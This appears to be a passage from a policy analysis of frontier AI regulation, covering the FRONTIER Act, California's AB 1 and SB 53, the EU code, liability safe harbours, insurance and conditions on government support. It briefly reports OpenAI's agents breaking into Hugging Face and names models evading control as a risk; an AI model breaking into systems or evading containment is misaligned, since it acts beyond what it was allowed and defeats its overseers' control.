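The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would normally follow a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if there was no time. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days and justify the order with evidence. A provisional order would expire within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model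 and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by slightly retraining the model.

One clause could interfere with conditional support. It makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a developer's use of a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause also covers "conditioning" that use. If the Department of Energy closed a federal site to a developer leasing it because the developer's model was about to cause a disaster, the developer could argue in court that only the Commerce Secretary had that power. The Department could probably still act on a lesser breach, such as a missing audit. Congress should exempt the terms of leases, grants and contracts from the clause, so that agencies can enforce them in an emergency without waiting for the Commerce Secretary.

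### The limits on state law

The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this provision is aimed at. A state might argue that an obligation already in force is not "new", and the courts would have to decide.

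Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years. The July text sets no end date. Any flaw in the federal scheme would therefore matter more, because no state could try a stricter one while Congress worked to fix it.

States would keep control over their own purchases of AI, so they could still make audits a condition of buying it. Illinois, for example, might lose the power to require audits of every frontier developer but could still refuse to buy from one that had not been audited.

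### The politics of the bill

Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee session in September to add rules on containing models to the bill (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). President Trump also remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

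The bill's chances may be better in the next Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill, and the President could still veto it.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company has backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. OpenAI risks little by supporting "parts" of a bill while nobody has to vote on it, and it could still oppose any parts that turn out to be expensive.

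Anthropic circulated a draft of its own, which Politico published in October. The terms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays them, are looser than the FRONTIER Act's in several ways:

- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they would not need a licence.
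- They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator who found a serious danger in the second week of a three-month review could wait until the end.
- The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. A model that helped someone make nerve gas would apparently not qualify.

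Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. This seems right if the draft would replace powers such as the export control authority used to shut down Anthropic's own models for 19 days. The FRONTIER Act would also rule out the use of other federal powers in an emergency, but it would let the Secretary act first and defend the decision afterwards.

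It is unclear how far the draft represents Anthropic's settled view. In October a spokesperson called the draft's proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on, but the company also promised to reword the part on state laws. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*).

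### California's next step

SB 53 relies on developers to design their own precautions and gives government some means of checking them. The law is weaker than the original proposal. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

California is still settling how the law will work. Ziosi lists the main choices, including which companies to cover, how much detail to require in a framework, and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for audits because many frameworks are vague.

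A problem with the incident reports became apparent in the summer of 2026. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, notes that it is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face met the reporting threshold. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

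On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would make California's system much stricter. Its toughest rules would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The state would assign evaluators to work inside these companies. All frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. They would also have to report a serious incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in immediate danger. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

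AB 1 would reach further than the federal bill. A company that spent $200 million a year would be well inside AB 1's top group but would fall short of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over three years. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1 also lowers the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the federal figure. Most importantly, the state would choose the evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers choose their own, an arrangement that helped produce years of false reports in Gujarat. If Congress passed the federal bill unchanged, it would probably override AB 1 and its better method of choosing evaluators.

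Legislators introduced several other bills on the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. SB 27 would cap the share of its computing power that a company can use for AI research and set a minimum share for safety and security. To check compliance, an auditor would need reliable figures on how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic removed that subject from METR's assessment in October.

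Mowshowitz supports both AB 1 and SB 27, and cites employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who welcome them, though their support does not commit their employers. The state's attorney general co-sponsors both bills, which makes them more serious than most first drafts, but legislators have not yet voted on either. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, found in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits.

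### Outside evaluation under the European code

The EU combines legal duties with a form of legal protection. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they have done so. A company that does not sign the code has to persuade regulators by other means. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that violate the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

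Companies that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for severe risks, with two exceptions. They can skip the outside tests if the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

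The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but developers could come to use it routinely. A developer might offer poor access and a low fee, receive no suitable applications, and then release the model under it. An official reviewing the case should ask for the terms of the offer. The code's outside tests also cover only the model, so a company could satisfy them despite poor security or management.

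### Protection from lawsuits

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body a defence in lawsuits over injuries. The version Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 omitted that defence and created a voluntary scheme for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs).

Passing an audit might still help a developer in court, because judges and juries can treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, though they do not have to accept it as proof. In a 1932 American case, a court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. The judge reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A safe harbour would reduce the court's discretion.

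The case for doing so rests on five premises:

1. Developers face lawsuits whose results they cannot predict.
2. They would pay for more certainty by accepting an audit and improving their precautions.
3. The audit standard demands at least as much care as a court would.
4. Auditors can tell who meets the standard, and report it honestly.
5. The improvements prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have prevented.

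Courts have had little time to decide what reasonable care means for a general-purpose model, so developers are uncertain about their liability. How much they would pay to reduce that uncertainty depends on the harm they might cause. For example, a developer with a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and an even chance of losing in court if it does, has an expected liability of $100 million a year. If certification cut its chance of losing to 10 per cent, its expected liability would fall to $20 million, so it would spend up to $80 million a year on meeting the standard.

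Legal protection does least to encourage audits against the worst disasters. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay $1 trillion in damages, so it already ignores most of that loss when it considers its own finances, and protection from such a claim is worth little to it. A safe harbour would mainly attract developers worried about ordinary injuries, so the certification should cover those injuries as well as catastrophes.

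The premise about the standard is the hardest to defend, because technology would quickly overtake any standard written this year. Without a complete defence, a court judging an accident in 2028 could ask what a careful developer would have done in 2028. With one, the court would ask only whether the developer held a valid certificate, even if everyone in the industry knew the test behind it was out of date.

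Lawsuits also uncover information that may help regulators and other victims, because a claimant's lawyers can demand internal messages and test results. If a certificate ended most cases early, the public would depend more on the auditor to find the same documents.

### What happens to victims

The most serious objection is that people would go without compensation. If a certified medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the patient suffers $2 million in losses, somebody has to bear them. The outcome depends on the strength of the protection:

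| Effect of certification | What the patient could recover |
|---|---|
| Evidence of reasonable care | $2 million, if other evidence of carelessness outweighs it |
| Presumption of reasonable care | $2 million, but only with evidence strong enough to overcome the presumption |
| Protection from punitive damages | $2 million if the claim succeeds, but no extra sum meant to punish |
| Complete defence | Nothing from the developer, even if it was careless |

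Supporters can reasonably reply that many victims recover nothing now, because proving what went wrong inside an AI system is slow and expensive, so preventing injuries may do more for the public than preserving lawsuits. They can add that lawmakers could pair the protection with a compensation fund. Since the 1980s the United States has taxed vaccine doses to pay people injured by them, and claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

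A fund would work well for the patient but would be too small for a catastrophe. If five developers each paid in $100 million a year, the fund would hold $5 billion after ten years with no claims, a tenth of the cost of a $50 billion disaster. Government would have to cover the rest or leave victims without full compensation.

Critics also object that a safe harbour rewards lenient auditors. In the earlier example, a pass is worth $80 million a year to the developer, while an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer with poor precautions would have a very strong reason to look for an auditor that would approve it. The danger would be greater if lawmakers protected both parties. The FRONTIER Act gives licensed IVOs broad immunity from liability for catastrophes but gives developers none. If a later law added a complete defence for developers, neither a developer that caused a disaster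 nor the auditor that wrongly approved that developer would normally have to pay the victims.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by having a public body assign the auditor. They could also limit the protection to the risks the auditor examined, and cancel it if the developer withheld evidence or changed the system after the audit. Even with these terms, current audits are not reliable enough to justify a complete defence. Protection from punitive damages is easier to justify because it benefits careful developers, and the patient could still recover the $2 million if the auditor had passed the system by mistake.

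### How insurers could use audits

A government has to decide whether to lease land to a developer, whereas an insurer can charge a riskier company more. Even a fairly unreliable audit may therefore be useful to an insurer.

Suppose that half of all developers have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an insured loss of $500 million, and the other half have a 5 per cent chance. Without an audit, the insurer cannot tell the two groups apart, so it expects to pay an average of $15 million a year on each policy. Now suppose an audit passes 90 per cent of the safer group and 30 per cent of the riskier group.

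| Result | Average chance of a loss | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 3 per cent | $15 million |
| Pass | 2 per cent | $10 million |
| Fail | 4.5 per cent | $22.5 million |

The audit wrongly passes nearly a third of the risky companies, which would worry an official giving out federal land. But it lets the insurer charge a company that fails $12.5 million more than one that passes, before costs and profit, so a developer that failed would have a reason to fix its problems and ask for a new audit. The insurer could also require notice of major changes, exclude uses the auditor had not examined, or make the developer pay the first part of any loss to keep it careful.

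Insurers would struggle to put percentages on these risks. Car insurers learn them from millions of drivers, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and none has caused a loss on the scale that matters most. A premium might reflect little more than the insurer's guess and its desire for business. One flaw in a popular model could also lead to thousands of claims at once, so insurers couldn't rely on the usual assumption that one customer's bad luck is offset by the good luck of others.

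A government could require insurance as a condition of support. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared pool. In return, the law limits their liability. An AI developer on federal land could face a similar duty, perhaps to carry $1 billion of cover. The insurer would then have a financial reason to read the audit carefully, and a refusal to insure would give officials an early warning. Insurance should supplement the safety condition, because an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit.

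### Mandates compared with conditions

A legal mandate covers even developers that would give up a government lease to avoid an audit. It also avoids rewarding companies for staying out of public programmes.

Conditions on government support can cover some companies that the statutes do not. The research company with $8 billion in spending and no sales would not face audits under the FRONTIER Act, but the Department of Energy could still require one before giving it a federal site. A condition can also bind a data-centre builder, which does not train models and so falls outside a law on frontier developers. And an agency may be able to add a condition under its existing powers, while the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wait for another Congress.

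The cost to smaller developers depends mainly on the threshold. Audits have large fixed costs, so the same $1 million review weighs very differently on different companies:

| Developer's annual spending on AI | Audit cost as a share of spending |
|---|---|
| $3.3 billion, about the minimum for a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act | 0.03 per cent |
| $333 million, about the minimum for a large developer under the Act | 0.3 per cent |
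| $100 million, the level above which AB 1's strictest rules apply | 1 per cent |
| $10 million, a start-up | 10 per cent |

Safety rules with thresholds like these seem unlikely to entrench the biggest companies, though critics often warn that such rules will. Mowshowitz argues that the California bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Conditions on government support pose a greater risk to start-ups, because an agency that required the same audit for every grant would impose the 10 per cent cost that the statutes avoid. A developer of any size that sells in Illinois, California and Europe might also have to answer much the same questions several times, so regulators should accept each other's evidence where the standards match.

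A mandate would make some conditions redundant. If the law required an adequacy assessment every six months, the Department of Energy would have no good reason to commission another for the Ohio site. It could write the existing assessment into the lease and require OpenAI to give it the full report, because the FRONTIER Act gives full access only to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General.

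The lease could also penalize safety weaknesses that the bill does not. If an IVO reported a serious weakness in a developer's safeguards that did not pose an imminent risk of catastrophe, the developer would owe no fine under the bill for the weakness itself and might leave it in place for years. Under a lease condition, the Department could withhold the next part of the site until the IVO confirmed the repair.

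## How results should decide support, and whether refusal is believable

Suppose the Ohio lease lets the Department of Energy withhold part of the site after a bad audit. Officials would still have to decide how bad a result must be, how much of the site to withhold and for how long. They would also have to be willing to withhold it.

### Four ways to link a result to support

Under a pass-or-fail rule, a developer gets all of the support or none. Graded support rises with the quality of the audit result. Staged payments arrive in parts, each after a new audit. With a clawback, the developer gets all of the support at once but has to return it if the developer later breaks a condition.

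Suppose the support is worth $1 billion, and the standard requires safeguards that block at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests. Three hypothetical developers apply. Alder's safeguards block 94 per cent. Birch's safeguards block 80 per cent in March and 97 per cent by September. Cedar passes easily, but a year later it removes most of its filters to make its product faster.

| Method | Alder narrowly fails | Birch improves after failing | Cedar turns unsafe after being paid |
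|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Gets nothing | Gets $1 billion in September, if it may reapply | Keeps $1 billion |
| Graded, from nothing at 90 per cent to the full sum at 95 | Gets $800 million | Gets nothing in March and the full sum in September, if it may reapply | Keeps $1 billion |
| Five yearly payments of $200 million | Waits for its first payment until it fixes the problem | Starts six months late | Keeps $200 million and loses the rest unless it restores the filters |
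| Clawback after an initial pass | Gets nothing | Gets $1 billion in September, if it may reapply | Owes $1 billion, if government can collect it |

Under the pass-or-fail rule, Alder gets the same result as a developer with no safeguards. If the auditor tried 1,000 dangerous requests, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points, so Alder might meet the standard. An official who knows this will be tempted to round up, and the next applicant, with 93 per cent, will ask for the same favour. But the rule is simple, so outsiders can easily check whether officials followed it.

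Graded support is fairer to Alder and still gives it a $200 million incentive to improve. But it pays a developer that has not met the standard, and it needs an accurate scale, which most safety requirements lack. A more practical approach is to let the audit results determine what the developer may do with the support. For example, a developer with mediocre security could run small models at a federal site but not store its most capable model there.

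Staged payments work best against Cedar because the government can still withhold later payments. That leverage shrinks with each payment, and the half-finished campus becomes more embarrassing to abandon. Agencies could hold back a large share of the funding until the end, or rely on benefits they provide continuously, such as electricity.

A clawback could in principle recover the most from Cedar, but Cedar may have spent the money, and a developer whose model has just caused a disaster may be bankrupt. The government would then have to claim alongside the other creditors. A bank guarantee avoids this problem, but only up to the amount guaranteed.

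For a site like the one in Ohio, releasing support in stages, backed by a bank guarantee, seems the best choice. Each stage could depend on a few pass-or-fail duties, and auditors would give grades only where they have a reliable measure.

### When meeting the standard pays

Let S be how much more the support is worth to the developer than its best private alternative, and let C be the cost of meeting the standard. A developer passes the audit with probability p if it meets the standard and with probability f if it does not. If the developer fails, government withholds the support with probability w.

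A developer that meets the standard loses the support only if it fails by mistake and government then refuses, which has a probability of w(1 − p). For a developer that falls short, the probability is w(1 − f). Meeting the standard therefore raises the chance of getting the support by w(p − f), and it pays only if

w(p − f)S > C.

Suppose S is $1 billion, C is $150 million, p is 0.95 and f is 0.60. If w is 0.5, meeting the standard is worth 0.5 × 0.35 × $1 billion, or $175 million, which is more than the cost. If w is 0.4, it is worth $140 million, and a developer that cares only about money will skip the work and risk refusal. The developer breaks even when the chance of refusal is about 43 per cent.

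A weak audit and officials' reluctance to refuse support compound each other because the formula multiplies them. The table shows what meeting the standard is worth if a better audit cuts the chance of a false pass to 0.25, and if officials become more willing to refuse.

| | Officials refuse after 80 per cent of failures | Officials refuse after 40 per cent of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Better audit (f = 0.25) | $560 million | $280 million |
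| Weaker audit (f = 0.60) | $280 million | $140 million |

With a cost of $150 million, the condition survives either weakness alone but not both together.

A bad audit can also make officials less willing to refuse support. Suppose half of all applicants meet the standard. If an audit passes 95 per cent of the developers that meet it and 60 per cent of those that don't (p = 0.95, f = 0.60), then 89 per cent of the developers that fail the audit don't meet the standard. A harsher audit with p at 0.70 and f at 0.35 has the same difference between p and f, so the formula gives the same incentive. But nearly a third of the developers that fail it would meet the standard, and an official who knew that would find it much harder to turn one away.

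Birch's case raises the question of retests. If developers can take the same audit twice and need to pass only once, a developer that falls short of the standard will pass 84 per cent of the time, assuming the results are independent. Meeting the standard is then worth about $158 million, even if the agency is certain to refuse support after two failures. With three attempts, it is worth $64 million. An agency should therefore allow a retest only after the developer has shown what it changed, and the auditor should concentrate on the part that failed.

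With staged payments, S includes only what the developer has not yet received. Before the last of Cedar's five payments, $200 million is left, so meeting the standard is worth at most $70 million.

### Support compared with the cost of delay

Developers lose time when they work to meet a standard. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, $1 billion of support equals less than six days of revenue.

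A delay would cost the company much less than its revenue suggests. While a new model waits for approval, the company keeps selling its existing ones. It also avoids the expense of running the new model, and many customers who wait will still buy it later. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter on sales of $17 billion.

A fairer estimate counts only the extra profit from the new model. If the model raised revenue by 10 per cent, and half of that remained after running costs, a month's delay would cost about $280 million. The figure could be higher if a rival released a better model in the meantime and kept the customers who switched.

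Even at this lower estimate, a three-day delay would wipe out the developer's $25 million margin in the example with w at 0.5, where it spends $150 million to gain $175 million. If refusal after a failure were certain, the margin would be $200 million, enough to cover about three weeks of delay. Agencies can avoid much of this cost by auditing during development, before a model is ready for sale.

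### Expecting a rescue

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said she expected a federal "backstop" to help the company finance its data centres. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* reports that when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she replied "Exactly." She later said the word "backstop" had muddied her point. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

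David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, ruled out a federal bailout. According to Quartz, he said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one fails, "others will take its place."

The same reasoning supports refusing a developer that fails an audit, because officials lose little by turning away one company if others can do its work. But it applies only to one company at a time. Weeks later, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession," according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. An official who believed both statements might refuse one unsafe developer but would hesitate to refuse five. Officials would therefore be least likely to refuse support if every leading model had the same flaw, which is also when the danger would be most widespread.

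A company can benefit from seeming too important to fail even if no rescue ever comes. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that this impression helps OpenAI raise money and makes it harder for politicians to end their support for AI. He attributes the impression to the stock market's dependence on AI, OpenAI's many deals with other companies and governments, and the growing strategic value of the technology. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) that OpenAI may be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials have to step in. She inferred this from the company's conduct and cited no document stating such an aim.

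Leicht doubts that the government would rescue OpenAI, because it employs few people compared with a carmaker, AI is unpopular, and other companies could take over its chips and staff. The last reason also matters to an agency with a site to lease. In Ohio, SB Energy could rent the data centres to another developer if OpenAI failed an audit. Officials would find it easier to refuse to support OpenAI if the lease let them change the tenant without closing the campus.

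### Government as a shareholder

Altman first suggested to the administration in 2025 that AI companies donate shares to a public wealth fund, according to Quartz. In June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). By July the figure under discussion was 5 per cent of each leading company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, PYMNTS reported that month (2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*). Senator Bernie Sanders wants half of the top companies' shares, with board seats and votes.

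Supporters want the public to share in the profits. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) contend in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want protection from regulation and Chinese competition.

According to Quartz, Warren worries that a government with shares in a developer would want to rescue it in a crisis and would be lenient on safety rules in the meantime. *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter scenarica, illustrates the conflict with OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, at which a 5 per cent stake is worth $42.6 billion. If a six-month hold on a new model cut the company's value by 10 per cent, the public would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. The fund's manager could object to the hold in good faith,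 since a manager's job is to protect the fund's value.

The newsletter prefers taxing AI companies to owning shares in them because a government that taxes them can still refuse them support. The difference is smaller than the newsletter suggests, because the 21 per cent federal tax on corporate profits already gives the Treasury a larger claim on future profits than a 5 per cent stake would. A stake would still make refusal harder, because the share price falls visibly on the day a regulator acts and a fund manager would have a duty to object, while lost tax revenue is spread over years and no fund manager is responsible for it.

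The size of the stake matters too. If the government owned half of the shares, its paper loss from the same hold would be $42.6 billion, which few officials could ignore. Board seats would let the government order safety measures directly, but it would then be judging its own decisions whenever it audited the company, and foreign customers might not believe the result. Quartz notes that allies might then question American AI much as Washington once questioned Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

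A government can also give up its conditions in exchange for shares. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, paying largely with grants it had already promised under the CHIPS and Science Act. In the deal, it gave up the clawback and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had already received. An AI developer that expected to fail an audit could propose a similar exchange. An agency that accepts shares should therefore keep the safety terms in a separate contract, and the fund should have no say in whether anyone enforces them.

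### The car industry loans

The rescue of General Motors (GM) and Chrysler shows what a government may do when a company it considers vital fails a condition. In December 2008 the Bush administration promised $13.4 billion in loans to GM and $4 billion to Chrysler. Both companies had to limit executive pay, submit restructuring plans by 17 February and show by 31 March that they could survive without further help. If they failed, the Treasury could demand repayment.

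On 30 March the Obama administration judged that neither company's plan was good enough. It gave GM 60 more days and Chrysler 30, with money to keep operating, rather than calling in the loans, and it made GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign. Both companies filed for bankruptcy that spring. The government eventually put about $50 billion into GM and took 61 per cent of the new company. It sold its last shares in December 2013, having lost more than $10 billion on the investment.

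Officials therefore enforced the test but not the penalty in the contract, and the companies got more money after failing than before. But while the government protected the factories, it made the owners pay for the failure. GM's old shareholders lost almost everything, and its creditors also took heavy losses. An AI agency could do the same by keeping a data centre open under a different tenant.

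A smaller part of the rescue worked almost automatically. The Italian carmaker Fiat received 20 per cent of Chrysler and could earn another 5 per cent for each of three tasks. It had to build a fuel-efficient engine in the United States, reach a target for sales abroad and produce an American-made car that could travel 40 miles on a gallon of fuel. Outsiders could check the result of each task, and Fiat had completed all three by January 2012.

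GM is also a test of Warren's objection, because the government regulated the safety of GM's cars while it owned the company. A faulty ignition switch in some GM models could cut the engine and disable the airbags. In 2010, when the government was GM's majority owner, the federal car-safety regulator considered opening an investigation and decided against it. GM's compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths. But the regulator had made the same decision in 2007, before the government owned any shares, so the case doesn't show that ownership made the regulator more lenient.

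The car companies had almost no other source of money, so the government could impose nearly any terms. Because OpenAI has other backers, the government would probably need to threaten to withdraw a smaller benefit that it was willing to take away.

### Refusing a supplier the military needs

Officials may also hesitate to refuse a developer because the armed forces use its models. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, examines a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security. In it, Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States is a major customer for a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

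The memorandum is meant to reduce this dependence by quickly bringing in several competing suppliers. It also makes testing a contract term and allows agencies to end contracts. Its clearest demand, however, is that no company disable or materially change a system in use without government approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. A developer could reasonably conclude that refusing a military request is riskier than failing a safety test.

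This demand could conflict with a safety audit. Suppose an auditor finds a serious flaw in a model that the Pentagon uses, and the developer wants to switch off the affected feature. If the Pentagon withheld its approval, the developer might have to leave the flaw in place or break its contract. The government should state in the safety condition which duty comes first, and keep a second supplier ready so that it can do without the first.

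Rivalry with China gives officials another reason to overlook a failed audit. Friar cited the need to stay ahead of China when she suggested the backstop. A three-month delay at every American company would halve a six-month American lead. But if one developer fails its audit and its rivals carry on, the country's lead depends on the most advanced company still working, which may have lost no time.

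Some failures would help China directly. A developer with poor security could lose its most capable model to foreign spies, which would erase the lead over China at once. Officials who care most about competition with China should therefore be especially willing to refuse support to a developer that does badly in a security audit. The argument for leniency is stronger when the audit concerns a harm that does not affect national power, such as bad medical advice.

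### When officials fail the wrong company

A government willing to refuse support can also refuse it for bad reasons, as the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk suggests. Warren's November 2025 letter raised the opposite worry, that support could be granted for bad reasons. She pointed to the administration's close ties with AI executives, whose contributions included millions of dollars for the president's new ballroom. An administration could fail a critic over an unexplained security concern and give a donor with the same audit result more time.

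The incentive formula shows what this does to developers in general. Let a be the chance that officials withhold support from a company that has passed. The condition for meeting the standard becomes

(w − a)(p − f)S > C.

Each percentage point of arbitrary refusal after a pass cancels a percentage point of deserved refusal after a failure. In the example with w at 0.5, a 10 per cent chance of being refused support as political punishment lowers the value of meeting the standard from $175 million to $140 million, which no longer covers the cost. If officials refused support as often after a pass as after a failure, an audit would give developers no incentive to meet the standard, however accurate it was, and they would do better to spend their money on lobbying.

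### Giving no support, or taking over the companies

Some critics would avoid these problems by ending support. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that a bailout has already begun. Its evidence includes federal investment in AI companies, tax subsidies, help with foreign sales and a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will power Microsoft's data centres. Under AI Now's definition, a bailout goes to a company or industry in danger of collapse, but most of these measures are subsidies to companies that were growing anyway. Such subsidies can be just as hard to justify as a bailout.

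The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues more broadly that the AI industry is not vital to the economy, that its collapse would not spread as a banking crisis does, and that rescues encourage reckless investment. It also says the industry's revenue would have to grow by orders of magnitude within a few years to pay its debts. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has since grown about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, so a collapse looks less certain than it did, though the argument about reckless investment does not depend on one.

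Ending support would remove the government's leverage to impose a safety condition, but Congress could still require audits by law. A legal mandate without subsidies would be coherent and probably cheaper. In the example, the government provides $1 billion of support to obtain $150 million of safety work, which is a poor bargain if the support has no other purpose. A condition makes more sense when the government has independent reasons to lease the land or buy the software. Senator Warren accepts such reasons in a letter from her office (2026), where she calls tax credits and loan guarantees important tools but objects to taxpayers bearing risks that enrich executives and investors.

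In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the government take full ownership of both developers if they fail financially. Research would move to something like a national laboratory, and the data centres would become a regulated utility. A public laboratory could publish its methods and, with no investors to please, could delay a release until an audit was finished.

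But a public laboratory would still need an outside auditor, because public owners have their own deadlines and secrets and can be harder to punish than a private company. The US government owned Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, and the Department of Energy oversaw safety there. In 1989 FBI agents raided the plant over environmental crimes, and the contractor that had run it later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million.

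Readers who commented on Schneier and Sanders's essay doubted that the current administration would run an AI laboratory for the public good. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes government control or ownership on principle. The fear of abuse is reasonable, because a government that owned the leading models could set its own limits on surveillance. Public ownership also wouldn't help an agency that must decide on a lease now, while both companies are private and expanding.

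### Making refusal believable

Published criteria would make it harder for officials to excuse a friend or punish a critic. Before anyone applies, the agency should announce what counts as a failure and how much support a developer would lose for each kind. It should also publish its decisions, removing only the dangerous details. If it refused Alder at 94 per cent and accepted a rival at 93, Alder could point to the difference in court. But criteria alone would not stop officials from ignoring a failure that nobody challenged, because the developer that benefited would have no reason to complain.

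Appeals protect developers from mistakes and political pressure, but they can weaken the incentive if they are too generous. Suppose appeals correct half of the mistaken failures, which raises p from 0.95 to 0.975, but also overturn a tenth of the correct ones, which raises f from 0.60 to 0.64. The gap between them falls from 0.35 to 0.335, and the incentive falls with it. Developers that fall short fail much more often, so overturning even a small share of their failures can outweigh the corrected mistakes. An appeal panel should therefore review the auditor's evidence and reasoning without giving the developer a fresh test. The panel should also have a deadline, or a developer could keep its support for years by appealing.

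The Department of Energy should not decide whether a developer has failed, for the same reason that it should not choose the auditor. It could negotiate the lease but not overrule a bad audit result. A named official outside the department could have the power to grant exceptions, and would have to give Congress reasons for each one. This would not restrain an administration determined to ignore its own rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, likewise says of the military memorandum that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

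Automatic terms go further by changing what happens when officials do nothing. Under an ordinary lease, the developer keeps its support unless someone acts to remove it. A better lease would release each new block of land or power only if the developer has a current audit pass, so an official who wanted to help a developer that failed its audit would have to act openly.

Since 1991, American law has required regulators to restrict a bank's business as its capital falls below set levels, and usually to close the bank soon after its capital almost runs out. These automatic rules did not prevent large losses in the 2008 crisis, partly because reported capital fell too late to give much warning. A safety condition based only on an annual audit could also take effect too late, so serious incidents and refusals of access should trigger it too.

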